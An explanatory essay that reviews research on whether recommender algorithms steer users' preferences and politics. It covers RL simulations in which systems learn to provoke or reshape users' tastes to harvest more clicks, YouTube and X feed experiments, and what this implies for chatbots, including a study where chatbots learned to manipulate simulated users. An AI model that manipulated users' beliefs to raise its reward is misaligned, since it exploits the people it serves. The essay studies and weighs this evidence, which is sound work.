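In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a system that recommends left-wing, centrist or right-wing articles. They assumed, with support from some research on social media, that people who see articles from the opposing side become keener on their own.

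Suppose the system makes 30 recommendations to a user who clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Each right-wing article raises the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing one by 5 percentage points, up to a ceiling of 75%. (The 5 points are invented. The other figures come from the simulation.)

| Plan | Clicks on right-wing articles | Clicks on left-wing articles | Expected total |
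|---|---|---|---|
| Show 30 left-wing articles | 0 | 30 × 0.40 = 12 | 12 |
| Show 7 right-wing articles, then 23 left-wing ones | 7 × 0.10 = 0.7 | 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 | 17.95 |

The algorithm gets about 50% more clicks by annoying the user first. This also makes the user easier to predict, as Russell's argument requires. Before the steering, the best guess is that the user won't click on a left-wing article, which is right 60% of the time. Afterwards, the best guess is that the user will click, which is right 75% of the time.

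Each right-wing article costs 0.3 clicks straight away and adds 0.05 clicks to every left-wing recommendation that follows. Showing $k$ of them at the start of $h$ recommendations therefore gains

$$k \times \left[\,0.05\,(h-k) - 0.3\,\right]$$

clicks, until the user reaches the ceiling. A single right-wing article pays off only if more than six recommendations follow it, so a system trained on the next click alone would never show one. The size of the effect on the user matters just as much. If each article raised later clicks by 1 point instead of 5, even 29 further recommendations would gain only 0.29 clicks, and steering would never pay.

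In the simulation, the system learned a plan with three phases. It worked out which side the user was on, then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing sources, and then mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it didn't try to steer centrists because it had no way to polarise them. A much simpler system earned similar rewards by recommending sources at random for a while and then sticking with whichever had done best. A company could apparently have avoided the steering with little loss of reward, but training repeatedly produced it.

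Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked how to judge the changes a recommender causes in users' tastes. Tastes also change for good reasons, so a good recommender wouldn't keep them fixed. The researchers scored what simulated users watched according to three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

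| Scored by | Short-sighted system | Long-term system | Long-term system with a penalty for shifting tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but what users watched had no value to them by their original tastes. The penalty fixed this and left engagement only about 8% below the short-sighted system's. The short-sighted system also shifted people's tastes, though less, so a system that can't plan ahead can still influence people.

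Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a simulation in which the incentive would show. In it, some tastes made users' choices less random, which made those users more rewarding to serve. The simulation can't show whether real political or cultural tastes work like this.

### Whether real systems look that far ahead

Deliberate steering of this kind can happen only if recommendations change people's tastes, the new tastes produce more reward, and training credits that reward to the earlier recommendation. Real systems meet the last condition only partly. YouTube's reinforcement learning system counted a viewer's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours, so it could learn to encourage a long evening of viewing, but hardly to change someone's politics over a year. Google's later work extends this period considerably by using signals linked to visits five months ahead, though those signals are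 themselves short-term behaviour.

A longer time horizon also makes learning harder. Over five months, a new job, an election or a baby can change what a person watches, and the system would have to separate the small effect of one recommendation from all of these. Platforms have enough data to detect some effects this small. But in 2022, Carroll and his co-authors wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

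### Audits of YouTube

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube's algorithm kept recommending more extreme versions of whatever people watched, and that this might be radicalising a great many of them. This early public concern about YouTube did not depend on the algorithm planning ahead.

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) examined 330,925 videos from 349 channels and over 2 million recommendations to find out whether two milder groups of channels, the "Intellectual Dark Web" and the "alt-lite", led viewers to the far-right "alt-right". Alt-lite videos were easy to reach from the Intellectual Dark Web, but alt-right videos were reachable only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations.

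People who commented on the milder channels were more likely to comment on alt-right ones later. But this kind of audit can't separate the algorithm's influence from what viewers already wanted, as Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

Audits that use automated accounts have a different weakness, which is that the accounts can lack a viewing history for the algorithm to respond to. Two early audits found that 5% and 16% of the paths they followed led from moderate to extreme channels. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) argues that such figures are probably too low for this reason. Haroon and colleagues later ran 100,000 accounts that imitated users, and the recommendations became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed them.

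Viewing records suggest that few people find extreme videos by accident. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube in the second half of 2020, along with the recommendations they saw. A small group did most of the viewing of "alternative" and extremist channels. These viewers had already expressed high levels of resentment about race or gender, and they often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Only 3% of people who didn't subscribe to any such channel watched one of these videos because of a recommendation.

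Among 200 million people, that 3% would be 6 million. But watching one video does not mean someone has been radicalised, and the most popular "alternative" channel was Joe Rogan's, which many viewers would not consider extreme. Chen and colleagues also warn that the people most easily drawn in may have been radicalised before their study began.

### What people would have watched anyway

To show that an algorithm pushes people towards extreme videos, researchers need to know what those people would have watched without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) came close to finding this out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. For each of 125 real users, most of them heavy viewers of far-right channels, they had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from the user's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos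 in that history. The other three followed simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation.

The accounts that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After about 30 of these, far-right videos had almost vanished from the sidebar, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

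This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's algorithm, at least in early 2023, was pushing viewers further to the right than they wanted to go. The experiment doesn't test Russell's claim, because automated accounts have no tastes to change. The real users had been watching YouTube for years, so earlier recommendations could have helped form the preferences that Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat as the users' own. They also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected how the algorithm responded.

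### Slanted recommendations and opinions

Liu and his co-authors measured beliefs directly. They built a website that looked like YouTube, recruited 8,883 people for four experiments, and used real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, people watched a video and then chose the next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Some people got two recommendations that matched the slant of the last video and two that opposed it, while others got three that matched and one that opposed.

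Slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points, and lowered it by 12 among conservatives. In most comparisons, the experiments found no clear effect on views about the policy, though each could reliably detect a change of 2 to 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The two exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 3 and 5 points in a conservative direction.

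The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" by giving people a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity made no detectable difference to people's opinions. But moderates who watched conservative videos ended up with somewhat different opinions from those who watched liberal ones, so the videos themselves could persuade.

People watched for an average of 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small, susceptible group. They also compared two mixtures of videos on the same subject, so the study doesn't show what would happen if an algorithm introduced people to a subject they had never thought about.

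### Facebook, Instagram and X

The largest experiments on a live platform took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. Guess and colleagues replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the latest posts from accounts the user follows. People with chronological feeds used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political posts, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

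This doesn't show that feed algorithms have little political influence, although many people took it as evidence of that. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) shows why. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm off and switching it on. The table shows the change in percentage points.

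| Outcome | Switching it on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects of switching the recommendation algorithm on were all unlikely to be due to chance, while the effects of switching it off were indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

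The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed more posts from political activists and conservatives, and 58% fewer from news organisations. Some people then followed conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off after years of use therefore leaves much of its influence in place, which could also explain the result on Facebook and Instagram.

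This is the best evidence so far that a feed algorithm has changed political opinions, but only about 1,200 people started with the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may have reacted differently from other users. The effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. The experiment also gives no evidence that X's algorithm had learned to change opinions. The algorithm favoured posts that got far more likes and comments, and a shift in opinion could be a side effect of that or of choices by X's owner.

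Researchers can also change a feed without the platform's permission. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing hostility to the other party, or support for undemocratic practices, up or down in people's feeds on X. This changed how people felt about the other party, unlike the changes tested in the Meta experiment and in Gauthier and his co-authors' experiment. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that reducing animosity may work where adjusting the balance of left and right does not, but notes that the experiment took place at the most heated stage of the 2024 election and measured only short-term effects.

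People who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised, according to Gauthier and colleagues. Deactivation before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result fell short of the threshold that study's researchers had set in advance. These experiments removed friends, groups and adverts along with the algorithm, so they can't show which of these mattered.

### Slow effects and changing platforms

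A weekly influence too small for an experiment to detect could add up to a large change over several years, but only if it lasts. Suppose a feed moves someone's opinion by 0.1 points a week. After seven weeks the change would be at most 0.7 points, which every experiment described here would miss. If none of it faded, it would reach 26 points after five years. If it faded as quickly as the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, about 40% of which remained after a month, it would level off at around 0.5 points. What happened on X suggests one way the change could grow beyond that, since an account that someone follows keeps renewing the influence.

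Experiments on individuals also miss changes that affect everyone. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and creators may write more of them, and people with a chronological feed will see those too. Comparing people with and without the algorithm would then understate its total effect.

Platforms also change faster than researchers can study them. YouTube altered its algorithm in 2019 and said this halved the time people spent on recommended "borderline content" and harmful misinformation. The audit by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues dates from that year, and the more reassuring studies all came later. The early critics may have been right about YouTube in 2018, but nobody outside the company can recreate that version to check.

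In most of the YouTube research, people's own choices explain much of what they watch. This explanation is convincing for the heaviest viewers of extreme videos, who seek them out on several sites. But given the results from X, we should be more careful about treating a subscription as proof of what someone already wanted, because an algorithm may have suggested the channel.

### What carries over to chatbots

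The history of YouTube is a reason for caution about predicting mass manipulation by chatbots from an incentive or a simulation. The models of preference shift are logically sound, and some platforms do reward their algorithms for what users do later, but researchers have found modest effects on opinion, or none, where many people expected large ones. Williams and colleagues similarly showed that chatbots can learn to manipulate simulated users, but their result doesn't show that training has led chatbots to manipulate real people.

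The evidence from X also suggests that researchers testing chatbots would learn more by randomly giving different versions to people who are new to chatbots, then checking what they read and whom they trust. Experiments on people who have used a chatbot for years might show little, whether they secretly add a slant or remove one that users are used to. Recruiting new users will get harder as their number shrinks.

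Weak results for recommenders are little evidence about a chatbot that argues with someone directly, because experiments have already shown that a few minutes of argument with a chatbot can change opinions. The uncertainty is how often such conversations happen. People already spend hours on recommended videos and posts, so for recommenders the uncertainty is whether the selection changes their opinions. Switching on X's algorithm moved an overall index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations. That is a third of the effect of the single open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment, but over three times the effect of their eight weeks of covert persuasion. These comparisons are rough because the opinions were about different things.

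A chatbot may also learn to plan ahead more easily than a recommender. A recommender that changed someone's politics might have to wait months for the extra clicks, but a chatbot can influence a user in one message and benefit in the next. Williams and colleagues' chatbot did this in the smoking simulation, and the models of recommenders showed the same kind of steering.
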